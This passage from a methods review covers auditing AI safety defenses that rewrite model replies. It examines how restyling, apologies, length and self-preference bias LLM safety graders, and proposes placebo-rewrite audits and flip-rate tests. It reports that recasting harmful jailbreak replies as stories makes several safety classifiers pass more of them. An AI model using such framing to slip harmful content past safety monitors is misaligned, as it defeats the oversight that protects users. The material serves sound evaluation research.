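Wrappers make a clean test, but an answer rewriter changes the reply itself. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 JailbreakBench replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model restyle each one as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. People labeled the restyled replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The researchers then tested four safety classifiers.

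Rewriting replies as stories disrupted grading the most. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it passes as safe, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more harmless replies. Bulleted lists changed no classifier's false negative rate by more than 0.02, so restyling does not always harm grading.

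Given these error rates, a defense that only turned replies into stories would appear to cut the ASR by 16 points. The HarmBench classifier flagged 88% of the harmful originals and 22% of the harmless ones, or 55% of the balanced set. After the replies became stories, it flagged 64% and 14%, or 39%. The sample is small, however. The rise in the false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36 represents 12 of 50 replies, and Eiras and colleagues did not measure a noise floor.

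Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied graders that compare two replies and choose the safer one. They paired each reply with a copy that had one added feature, such as an apology at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. Across 11 graders, the net preference for the apologetic copy reached 98%, although one grader, Command R, strongly preferred the copy without the apology. In ordinary comparisons between two models, adding apologies to one model's replies moved its win rate by up to 15 points. Graders that agreed more often with people were not necessarily more robust.

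They also tested a panel of three graders, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. The panel was more robust than most single graders, but apologies still affected its judgments, so using a panel doesn't remove the need to measure the bias.

Longer phrasing had less effect on these safety comparisons. When a model made a reply wordier without changing its meaning, most graders were neutral or preferred the shorter version, and win rates between models changed by less than 2.5 points.

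Studies of quality grading disagree about the effect of length. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders and found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. Soumik found that two of those graders, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strongly preferred padded answers (bias scores of +0.44 and +0.40), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). The methods may explain the conflict, because Norman and colleagues used existing pairs of answers, which also differ in quality, while Soumik added padding to the same answer. Soumik's test is closer to what a wordy rewriter does.

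### Stronger graders

More capable graders seem to be less sensitive to style, but the evidence is indirect. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders, including Claude Opus 5, the same sets of 900 replies to jailbreak attempts. Some attacks had made the victim model present harmful content as fiction. In one set, the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 26 harmful replies of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B recognized none of them, Llama 3.3 70B recognized 2, and gpt-oss-20b recognized all 26. Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Bin Safi suggests that graders that reason before giving a verdict may be better at recognizing harmful content despite the fictional framing.

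This is not a flip-rate test, because each reply appeared in only one style and the reference was itself a model. It does allow a check that needs no extra grading, which is to count how often a grader uses each label. On another set, Llama 3.1 8B never used the label for compliance, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of replies because most of them were refusals.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model as graders on paraphrased, reformatted, shortened and lengthened replies. The graders were fairly robust on two safety benchmarks, but each test used only ten samples from a benchmark. Even if none of ten verdicts flips, the true flip rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

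Two other experiments used newer models but tested something else. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did not change beyond its noise floor, but that floor was 6.3%, so even a capable grader can be noisy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had a model paraphrase part of the reasoning in 285 records of failed tasks, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 located the faulty step about as accurately as before. None of these experiments measures how often a frontier grader changes a safety verdict on a large set of restyled replies, so an evaluator who uses such a grader still has to measure this.

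### Auditing a defense with its own rewriter

Published flip rates may not apply to a new defense, because they come from other wording and other replies. A better source of restyled text is a placebo rewrite by the defense's own rewriter. The audit has five steps:

1. Save the victim model's replies from the arm without rewriting, including refusals and borderline cases. Gong and colleagues trained their rewriter on moderately harmful replies because small changes in wording can shift the verdict there. An audit that uses only blatant cases could miss this.
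2. Make a placebo rewrite of each reply and check that the content survived. Whoever does this should not see the grader's verdicts, and should remove a failed rewrite together with its original.
3. Grade the originals and the rewrites three times each, with the rubric planned for the main experiment. The repeats on the originals give the noise floor.
4. Count the verdicts that change in each direction, using the majority of the three gradings, and run the McNemar test.
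5. Collect the openings and closings that the full defense often adds, such as apologies or warnings, and attach them to unedited replies. The placebo may not produce these phrases, and this step tests them without any risk of losing content.

A few hundred harmful replies are enough to rule out a large bias. If none of 300 verdicts flips, the true flip rate is probably below 1%.

The result needs to be in a form that an evaluator can compare with the headline gain. Let F be the number of original replies that the grader flagged as harmful. As before, b is the number of verdicts that move from harmful to harmless after the placebo rewrite, and c is the number that move the other way. Then

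net flip rate = (b − c) ÷ F.

If a defense changed only the wording, in the same way as the placebo, the measured ASR would fall by the net flip rate. In the quiz example, the placebo reduced the count from 60 to 46, so the net flip rate is 14 ÷ 60, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 34%. The full defense reduced the count to 20, a fall of 67%, which is more than wording alone can explain. If it had reduced the count only to 45, a fall of 25%, wording could explain the whole gain.

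The flip rate that invalidates a result therefore depends on how far ASR fell. An evaluator should stop trusting a headline gain when the upper end of the interval for the net flip rate reaches the proportional fall in ASR. A net flip rate of 20% could account for a fall in ASR from 60% to 48%, but not from 60% to 5%.

A smaller bias can still distort the size of a gain or the ranking of two similar defenses. Before running their experiment, Weng and colleagues set the smallest effect that would matter in practice at 5 percentage points above the noise floor. That cutoff is a convention, and they chose it for changes to the policy, but it is a sensible threshold for requiring human labels in both arms before publishing a figure.

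## Testing whether a grader favors its own model's text

The net flip rate doesn't show why a grader's verdicts shift. One possible cause is self-preference, where the grader favors text from its own model family. This can happen when a team with access to one strong model uses it, or a closely related one, for both rewriting and grading. Switching to another developer's grader would remove this bias, but it would do little if graders favor model-written prose in general.

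Most research on self-preference uses graders that pick the better of two answers. The findings apply directly to a defense's quality scores but less directly to its ASR, because a grader that rates its own model's text as better won't necessarily rate it as harmless.

### Raw win rates and self-recognition

Early studies counted how often a grader chose its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The self-preference score was the average probability the model gave to its own summary. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

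For every pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1. If both graders had judged the summaries the same way, a score of 0.6 for one model's summaries would have meant 0.4 for the other's. So each grader scored its own text higher than the other grader did. But the total doesn't show which grader was biased, or how much of a high score was deserved.

Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summary was their own, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their accuracy. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, although the correlation doesn't prove it. In another test, they labeled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored the summary falsely labeled as theirs on one of the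 two sets of articles. An evaluator should therefore not tell the grader which model rewrote a reply.

### Subtracting the quality of the answer

To account for quality, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract an estimate of how often the grader's answer deserves to win. Three unrelated models vote on each pair of answers, and their majority verdict serves as the "gold" judgment. The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

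DBG = share of pairs where the grader picks its own answer − share where the gold judges pick that answer.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, while the gold judges picked Qwen's answers in 54.5%, which gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, would suggest instead that Qwen slightly favors itself. The gold judges agreed with people on only 74 of 100 pairs from two other models, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

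A more serious problem is that poor grading can raise the DBG score even when the grader has no self-preference. If a grader picks at random and its own answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, it will pick them 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 40 points. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, and concluded that larger graders are less biased. The small model's score could have come entirely from guessing.

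### Comparing equally poor answers

Roytburg and colleagues check for this by having the grader also vote on another model's answers to the same questions. Let s(a, r) be the probability that the grader votes for answer a over a reference answer r. Let o be the grader's own answer and k an answer from another model. They then calculate

self-preference score = mean of s(o, r) over all questions

illegitimate self-preference = mean of s(o, r) over questions where o is worse than r

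excess for its own text = mean of [s(o, r) − s(k, r)] over questions where o and k are both worse than r.

In mathematics, code and multiple-choice tasks, an answer key or unit tests determine which answers are worse. In open-ended tasks, other models judge which are worse. A grader that chooses at random picks each of the two inferior answers half the time, so its excess is zero.

The table shows three of their results, with the middle column calculated from the other two. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test that Mahbub and Feng had used to study paraphrasing as a remedy for self-preference. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions.

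| Grader and task | Vote for its own inferior answers | Vote for other models' inferior answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |

Roytburg and colleagues took the answers and gold labels from the earlier study. Qwen2.5-7B voted for other models' wrong answers even more often than for its own, so its votes for its own wrong answers don't show bias. Gemma-2-9B does seem to favor its own text, since it gave its own inferior answers more than twice the vote it gave to others'. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7 points, voted almost at random. Bigger Qwen models favored their own inferior answers by a larger margin, 9.2 points for the 14B version and 11.9 points for the 32B version. A more capable grader may therefore make fewer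 mistakes but still favor its own text more.

Their abstract describes their best-known figure, 89.6%, as the share of self-preference covered by the findings that remained statistically significant, but their introduction describes it as the average share that the graders' uncertainty explains. The results table fits the introduction better. For each combination of grader and task, it lists the percentage by which illegitimate self-preference falls after they subtract the vote for other models' answers. These percentages average 89.6% over 50 combinations, excluding four on news summaries. The average weights every combination equally and includes falls of more than 100% where the excess was negative.

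In those 50 combinations, graders gave their own inferior answers an average of 39% of the vote, of which about 5 percentage points were excess. The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations. Self-preference is therefore real in many cases, but much smaller than the uncorrected scores suggest.

The method doesn't guarantee that the two losing answers are equally bad. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary experiment, GPT-4's excess was −18 points on one set of articles and −23 on the other. The competing summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. On mathematics, code and multiple-choice tasks, stricter matching gave broadly similar but noisier results.

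Changing the grader's prompt doesn't reliably remove the excess. Asking the grader to reason before voting cut Llama 3.3 70B's excess on one multiple-choice test from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's in mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a prompt that warned Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference corrected none of its biased votes.

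### When a model rewrites a person's text

In the experiments so far, each model wrote its answer from scratch. A rewriter starts from existing text, so the closest evidence comes from studies where a grader compares a person's text with a model's version of it.

For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed the summary from each résumé and had each of nine models write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's, shown in random order and without the rest of the résumé.

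After a statistical adjustment for features such as length and tone, GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%, a gap of 82 points. The five larger models had gaps of 67 to 82 points. Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries for three of the models, and all three models tended to pick their own version even where people preferred the human-written one.

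This design compares summaries of the same candidate, but the summaries can include different facts. In one example, the person's summary mentions solving network problems, while several of the models' versions mention a degree and fluency in Twi. A grader could prefer those versions because of the facts they include.

In a second version of the experiment, which is closer to what an answer rewriter does, the models edited the person's summary for clarity, with instructions to preserve the candidate's experience and qualifications. The preference for their own versions was generally weaker, but still exceeded 90 points for some models. The edits may have improved the writing, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate bias from a real gain in quality.

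Comparing two models' summaries helps because both are model-written. In the original experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, DeepSeek in about 64% of pairs and GPT-4o in about 70%. Self-preference therefore isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's choices in this comparison. DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B agreed less when comparing each other's summaries with their own. DeepSeek chose its own in about 85% of pairs, while Llama chose DeepSeek's in only 53%.

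When Xu and colleagues used people's choices to control for quality, they found no statistically significant self-preference between models, but the sample was too small to rule it out. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

They also tried two remedies for the graders' preference for AI summaries over people's. Telling the grader to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced Llama's gap from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Putting GPT-4o on a panel with two small Llama models reduced its gap to 30, but two coin tosses in place of the small models would have cut it to 41. A panel can look less biased because its weaker members add noise, which also makes it worse at detecting real differences.

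*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's, using descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models each wrote a version of every text. The same five then chose between the model's version and the human-written one, seeing each pair in both orders.

The human and model texts were matched in content more closely for some types of text than for others. For products, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the human-written description, and the models wrote new descriptions from those facts. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract, then wrote their own at roughly the same length. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries could contain different plot details from the human-written ones.

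The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written version.

| Text | Chosen by people, GPT-4 as writer | Chosen by models, GPT-4 as writer | Chosen by people, GPT-3.5 as writer | Chosen by models, GPT-3.5 as writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models favored GPT-4's product descriptions far more than people did, and the gap was smaller for the other types of text. Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human raters, six for each type, so the human percentages are rough. The averages also don't show whether each model favors its own writing or all of them favor model-written text.

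### Crossing rewriters with graders

The same experiment can test this, because every model judged every other model's text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the three 5×5 grids of writers and choosers. Some writers are popular with every chooser, and some choosers pick model-written text more often than others do. Żatuchin removed both effects and checked whether models still chose their own text unusually often.

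The remaining own-model preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, so a preference that large is unlikely in these data. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on the company's business, but the data are public.

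*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer family effect when graders compared two models' answers directly. The study used Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, and no model graded its own answers. On average, an answer received 6.7 points more support from a grader in its own family than from the other graders, and this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The effect may be larger here because the graders had no human-written text to reject, so differences between models could matter more.

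The grid has to compare different graders on the same text. If we instead measure how much more a grader supports its own family than other families, Qwen's bias in Awuni and colleagues' data looks like 16.0 points and Yi's looks like −0.4. These figures differ because Qwen wrote better answers and Yi wrote worse ones. When Awuni and colleagues compared graders on the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

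Part of the effect may come from familiarity. A grader can calculate how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer, and answers from its own family were about twice as predictable per token. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect. If it did, a rewriter from the grader's family could benefit even if the grader never recognizes the text.

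Without a full grid of graders and drafts, strict comparison graders can make a model seem to favor its own text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write drafts that broke an explicit instruction, such as writing in capital letters. After a program confirmed that an edit fixed the problem, the model that wrote the draft and a model from another family each decided whether to accept the edit. Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, while models from other families rejected 20.4%. This shows no sign that models protected their own drafts, although the study could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. On drafts by Llama 3.3 70B, Llama's rejection rate was 28 points lower than that of the comparison models, but Llama's rate was ordinary and those comparison models happened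 to be strict. Guey and Bougault recommend having every other family judge each draft.

To test whether a grader favors its own model's rewrites, the evaluator needs at least two rewriters and two graders. In an invented example, rewriters from developers A and B each edit the same 100 replies from the quiz assistant. Graders from both developers then count the leaks in both sets of rewritten replies.

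| | Leaks counted by grader A | Leaks counted by grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Text from rewriter A | 20 | 24 |
| Text from rewriter B | 30 | 26 |

Grader A counts 10 fewer leaks in rewriter A's text than in rewriter B's, but that alone isn't evidence of bias, because rewriter A may be better at removing leaks. Grader B also counts fewer leaks in rewriter A's text. The comparison that matters is between graders on the same text. Grader A counts four fewer leaks than grader B in rewriter A's text and four more in rewriter B's, so it isn't simply more lenient. The excess on same-family pairs is

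(24 + 30) / 2 − (20 + 26) / 2 = 4 leaks.

If this excess applies equally to both families, grader A's count of 20 should be about 24. If grader A counted 60 leaks before rewriting, the reduction is then about 36 instead of the measured 40. But a 2×2 grid can't show whether both graders favor their own family or only one does, so finding that out requires a third family.

Four leaks could also be chance. If the graders disagree on 10 of the 100 replies in each row, the standard error of the excess is about 2.2 leaks per 100 replies, and using 400 replies per row would reduce it to about 1.1. That error applies only to these models. For a general claim about self-preference, adding models helps more than adding text. Żatuchin estimates that a grid of five models with 200 choices per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per cell raises that chance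 to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices per cell raises it to 86%.

An evaluator checking only one defense can run a smaller test. The arm with a rewriter from another family already supplies the second row, so the evaluator only has to add a second grader. The original replies should form a third row, because the victim model that wrote them also belongs to a family. If the grader is lenient toward that family, it will count too few leaks before rewriting and make the defense look weaker than it is.

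A grid can't detect a bias that all its graders share. In the quiz example, 26 answers leaked after rewriting, so the corrected count of 24 is still two too low. If both graders miss the same polite leaks, adding a grader from another developer won't reveal them. The product descriptions suggest that this shared bias can be much larger than self-preference, so the evaluator still needs the placebo arm and human labels.

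## Giving both arms the same style

An evaluator who can't find an unbiased grader can instead give the defended and undefended replies the same surface style, so that a grader's bias toward polished prose affects both arms alike. The evaluator can do this by rewriting the undefended replies too or by rewriting replies twice. Another option is to leave the text unchanged and adjust the scores for length and formatting. Each method relies on an assumption about how rewriting changes a text, and that assumption can fail when the rewriter is meant to make replies safer.

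### Rewriting the undefended replies

The placebo arm is the simplest way to match style. Let S be the rewriter with its safety instruction and P the same rewriter with the placebo instruction. The evaluator compares the defended replies S(y) with P(y) instead of with the originals y. This assumes that the safety instruction doesn't change the prose in a way that affects the grader, so the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

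The two instructions should differ only in what they say about safety. For the quiz app, "Rewrite this reply so that it doesn't reveal the answer" would become "Rewrite this reply and keep everything it reveals", with the same lines about tone, length and layout after each. Small differences in wording matter. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" reply produces different kinds of rewrites from asking for a more helpful reply with extra information. They also found that GPT-4o often answered a text phrased as a question, so they told it to rewrite the question instead. They advise reading a batch of rewrites, tightening the instruction and trying again. An evaluator should do this on practice items, before seeing any grades.

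To check the assumption, the evaluator can run both instructions on harmless replies. The safety rewriter has nothing to remove, so both sets of rewrites should have about the same length, layout and number of apologies. If S adds a warning to a harmless hint and P doesn't, the styles don't match, and the warning's effect on the grader's score can still look like a safety gain.

### Rewriting twice

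RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, measures how a grader responds to one attribute of a text. Their graders are reward models, which give each reply a numerical quality score. Comparing replies that have the attribute with replies that lack it also picks up any other differences between the two groups. Asking a model to change only the attribute doesn't fully solve this, because the model also tidies the text. RATE therefore rewrites the text a second time to change the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites.

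Let g(y) be the grader's score for reply y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. The estimated effect for a single reply is

if y has the attribute: g(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − g(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: g(Re(y, 1)) − g(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average over all replies estimates the attribute's effect on the score. Averaging over only one kind of reply can give a different result, because adding an attribute may not have the opposite effect of removing it. For a defense, the replies that start out harmful matter most.

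One of their tests asked whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the opening. The scores for one review were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

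Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling in both. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews both moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

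In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the grader and estimated the effect of a review's length on its score, which should be about zero. They changed the mix of roughly 9,000 reviews in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The plain comparison's estimate changed a lot as the mix changed. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, while RATE's didn't move.

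They also applied RATE to several leading reward models, where nobody knows the true effects. The plain comparison gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of these models was built to correct biases in another, including a bias toward length, and RATE's estimates suggest that it improved less than it first appears. Rewriting is also fairly cheap, at about $60 to produce both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews.

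### Why the side effects cancel

The method relies on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting, such as corrected spelling, must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. They must also add to the score without interacting with the attribute. Under the second assumption, the score of a reply with attribute w and side features v is

g = a(w) + b(v).

Each rewrite replaces v with new side features. Under the first assumption, these contribute the same amount on average, B, in either direction. For a reply that starts with the attribute, the expected differences are

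two rewrites: [a(1) + B] − [a(0) + B] = a(1) − a(0)

original and one rewrite: [a(1) + b(v)] − [a(0) + B] = a(1) − a(0) + [b(v) − B].

The last bracket is the effect of the tidying, which a single rewrite leaves in the estimate. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under these assumptions, but they present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

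They also suggest changing the attribute and then changing it back, which would restore the original scores if rewriting changed only the attribute. When they did this for the sentiment of chatbot replies, the distribution of scores shifted, so the rewriter had changed something else. An evaluator can also add typos to some of the originals. If the estimate changes, the side effects aren't canceling out.

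### When the attribute is safety

In the quiz example, the attribute is whether a reply leaks the answer. The original reply is "lol it's Canberra, everyone says Sydney." The safety rewrite gives a hint about a city that Australia built to be its capital. A second rewrite restores the leak by saying "The answer to question seven is Canberra." The grader then compares two tidy replies, only one of which contains the answer.

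The second rewrite is a problem for dangerous requests because the rewriter would have to put harmful details back into a safe reply. It may refuse, or it may lack the information to restore what the first rewrite removed. Full RATE is therefore better suited to harmless stand-ins, such as the school mathematics that Nikolić and colleagues instructed models to refuse.

For real attacks, an evaluator can finish both arms with the same placebo rewrite and compare P(S(y)) with P(P(y)). Every reply is then rewritten twice, and nobody has to ask a model to restore harmful content. But the grader reads text that no user would see, so this comparison can only supplement a test of the defense's actual output.

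Safety rewriting probably violates the assumption about direction. A rewriter that makes a reply safer may add hedges, apologies or warnings. Restoring a leak or following a placebo instruction gives it no reason to add them. Some graders react strongly to such phrases, as Zhou and colleagues found with token refusals.

The quiz numbers show how this could inflate a gain. The grader counted 46 leaks in the placebo arm and 20 of the 26 real leaks in the defended arm. If the defense also added a warning to every reply, and the grader caught only 60% of leaks that came with a warning, the grader would count about 16 leaks in the defended arm. The gain over the placebo would rise from 26 leaks to 30, even though the defense prevented no more leaks than before.

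A hedged placebo can test for this. The evaluator tells the placebo rewriter to keep all the content and add the kinds of warnings that the defense adds. If the gain disappears, the warnings explain it. The final placebo rewrite in P(S(y)) may not remove the warnings, since a rewriter told to keep all the content could reasonably treat a warning as content.

Rewriting back can also overshoot. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a neutral reply that called a fish soup "one great example" of its kind scored 0.100. The positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and scored 0.102. The rewrite back called it "disappointing", which cut the score to 0.051. The original had no clear negative sentiment to return to. A borderline reply could likewise end up more blatantly harmful than the original, which would make the defense seem to prevent more harm than it does.

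The assumption that side effects simply add to the score almost certainly fails for yes-or-no verdicts. In the quiz example, polished prose hides some leaks but can't lower the verdict on a harmless reply, which is already zero. The effect of style therefore depends on whether the reply leaks, which is why the placebo comparison understated the number of leaks that the defense prevented. If the grader reports a probability or a score on a scale, style can also affect harmless replies, so the assumption may come closer to holding.

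### Adjusting the scores for length and formatting

A regression can adjust for style without any rewriting. The best-known example comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. On AlpacaEval, a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The grader tends to prefer longer replies, so the researchers fitted a regression to its choices:

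log-odds of preferring the model = model term + instruction term + φ × tanh(d ÷ standard deviation of d).

Here d is the difference in length between the two replies, and φ measures how much length matters for that pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length counts for less and less. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of what the win rate would have been if the replies had been equally long.

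To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary replies ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with a ranking of models based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

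That human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a site now called Arena, where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote. Their votes depend on style too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into ratings. They divided each length difference by the two replies' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short replies than between long ones. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

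Arena still adjusts its ratings in this way, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the list of features to emoji and five levels of sentiment. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two further biases, which appeared in May 2026 in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favored the reply on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each. In August 2025, it had also turned off style control by default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Adjustments estimated on ordinary chat may therefore not apply to safety verdicts.

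These regressions assume that the listed features cover all the style that matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many methods for correcting only the biases that researchers thought of in advance. It instead trains a reward model on extra pairs of answers. Some pairs differ in a real quality, such as factual accuracy. Others appear under an unrelated question, so neither answer is relevant and the correct verdict is a tie. An evaluator could also test a quality grader by showing it the answers under an unrelated question. If the grader still prefers the rewritten answer, it is probably responding to style.

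Adjusting for style also requires style to vary enough within each arm. A leaderboard compares many models that write in different ways, but an ablation may have only one rewriter. If that rewriter always uses bulleted lists and the victim model never does, no regression can separate the effect of the lists from the effect of the defense. A placebo arm solves this by supplying undefended replies in the rewriter's style.

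Dubois and colleagues showed that adjusting for length can inflate a win rate when length and quality are hard to separate. They cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large length effects reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2%.

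Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long, so adjusting for length in a regression may remove a real fall in harmful verdicts as if it were an effect of length. The adjustment is therefore safer for quality scores on ordinary questions, which both arms should answer, than for the ASR.

### When matching the style increased the bias

Making two texts sound alike doesn't always make a grader fairer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by making it harder for graders to recognize their own writing. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. The same models then acted as graders, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. They saw each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded choices that changed with the order.

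Their measure, harmful self-preference, is how often a grader chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong. It doesn't include the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues later added, so some of what it counts may be ordinary error. Changes in the measure are still informative, because the questions and correct answers stay the same.

The first change was tiny. A model outside the group of graders replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. Accuracy on these cases rose for the original graders and for four more that Mahbub and Feng tested:

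| Grader | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong: before → after | Recognizes its own answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonyms might have worked by making the answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng ran a control in which graders compared two answers from other models, with the same synonym changes. The graders' preferences moved much less than when the altered answer was their own. If the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, preferences should have moved about as much in both cases.

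They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change. Five people judged each pair without knowing which version was the original, and the 2,500 judgments showed no difference in quality. A consistent preference of 53% to 47% would probably have shown up if the judgments were independent. Damaged quality is therefore unlikely to explain the synonym result.

It is less clear that weaker self-recognition explains the gain in accuracy. Mistral-Small gained the most, 6.7 points, but it already rarely recognized its own answers, and its recognition rate fell by only 1.2 points. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the grader's own answer was right, rose for six of the nine graders but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

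Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each grader paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own words. Graders became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further.

Their explanation is that agreement becomes the main influence when style no longer separates the answers. A grader that chose option B would still choose it, so it can recognize and prefer the answer that matches its choice. To compare the two influences, they swapped the reasons, showing each grader its own option with the competitor's reason and the competitor's option with the grader's reason. The three stronger graders became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when their own writing supported it. The two weaker graders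 became less accurate.

The swap doesn't fully separate style from content, because a strong model may also write a more convincing reason. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length. The paraphrase result could also have arisen because the grader paraphrased only the competitor's answer and might have weakened an argument it disagreed with. The human study and the third-party control tested the synonyms, not these paraphrases. RATE avoids such one-sided comparisons by rewriting both texts.

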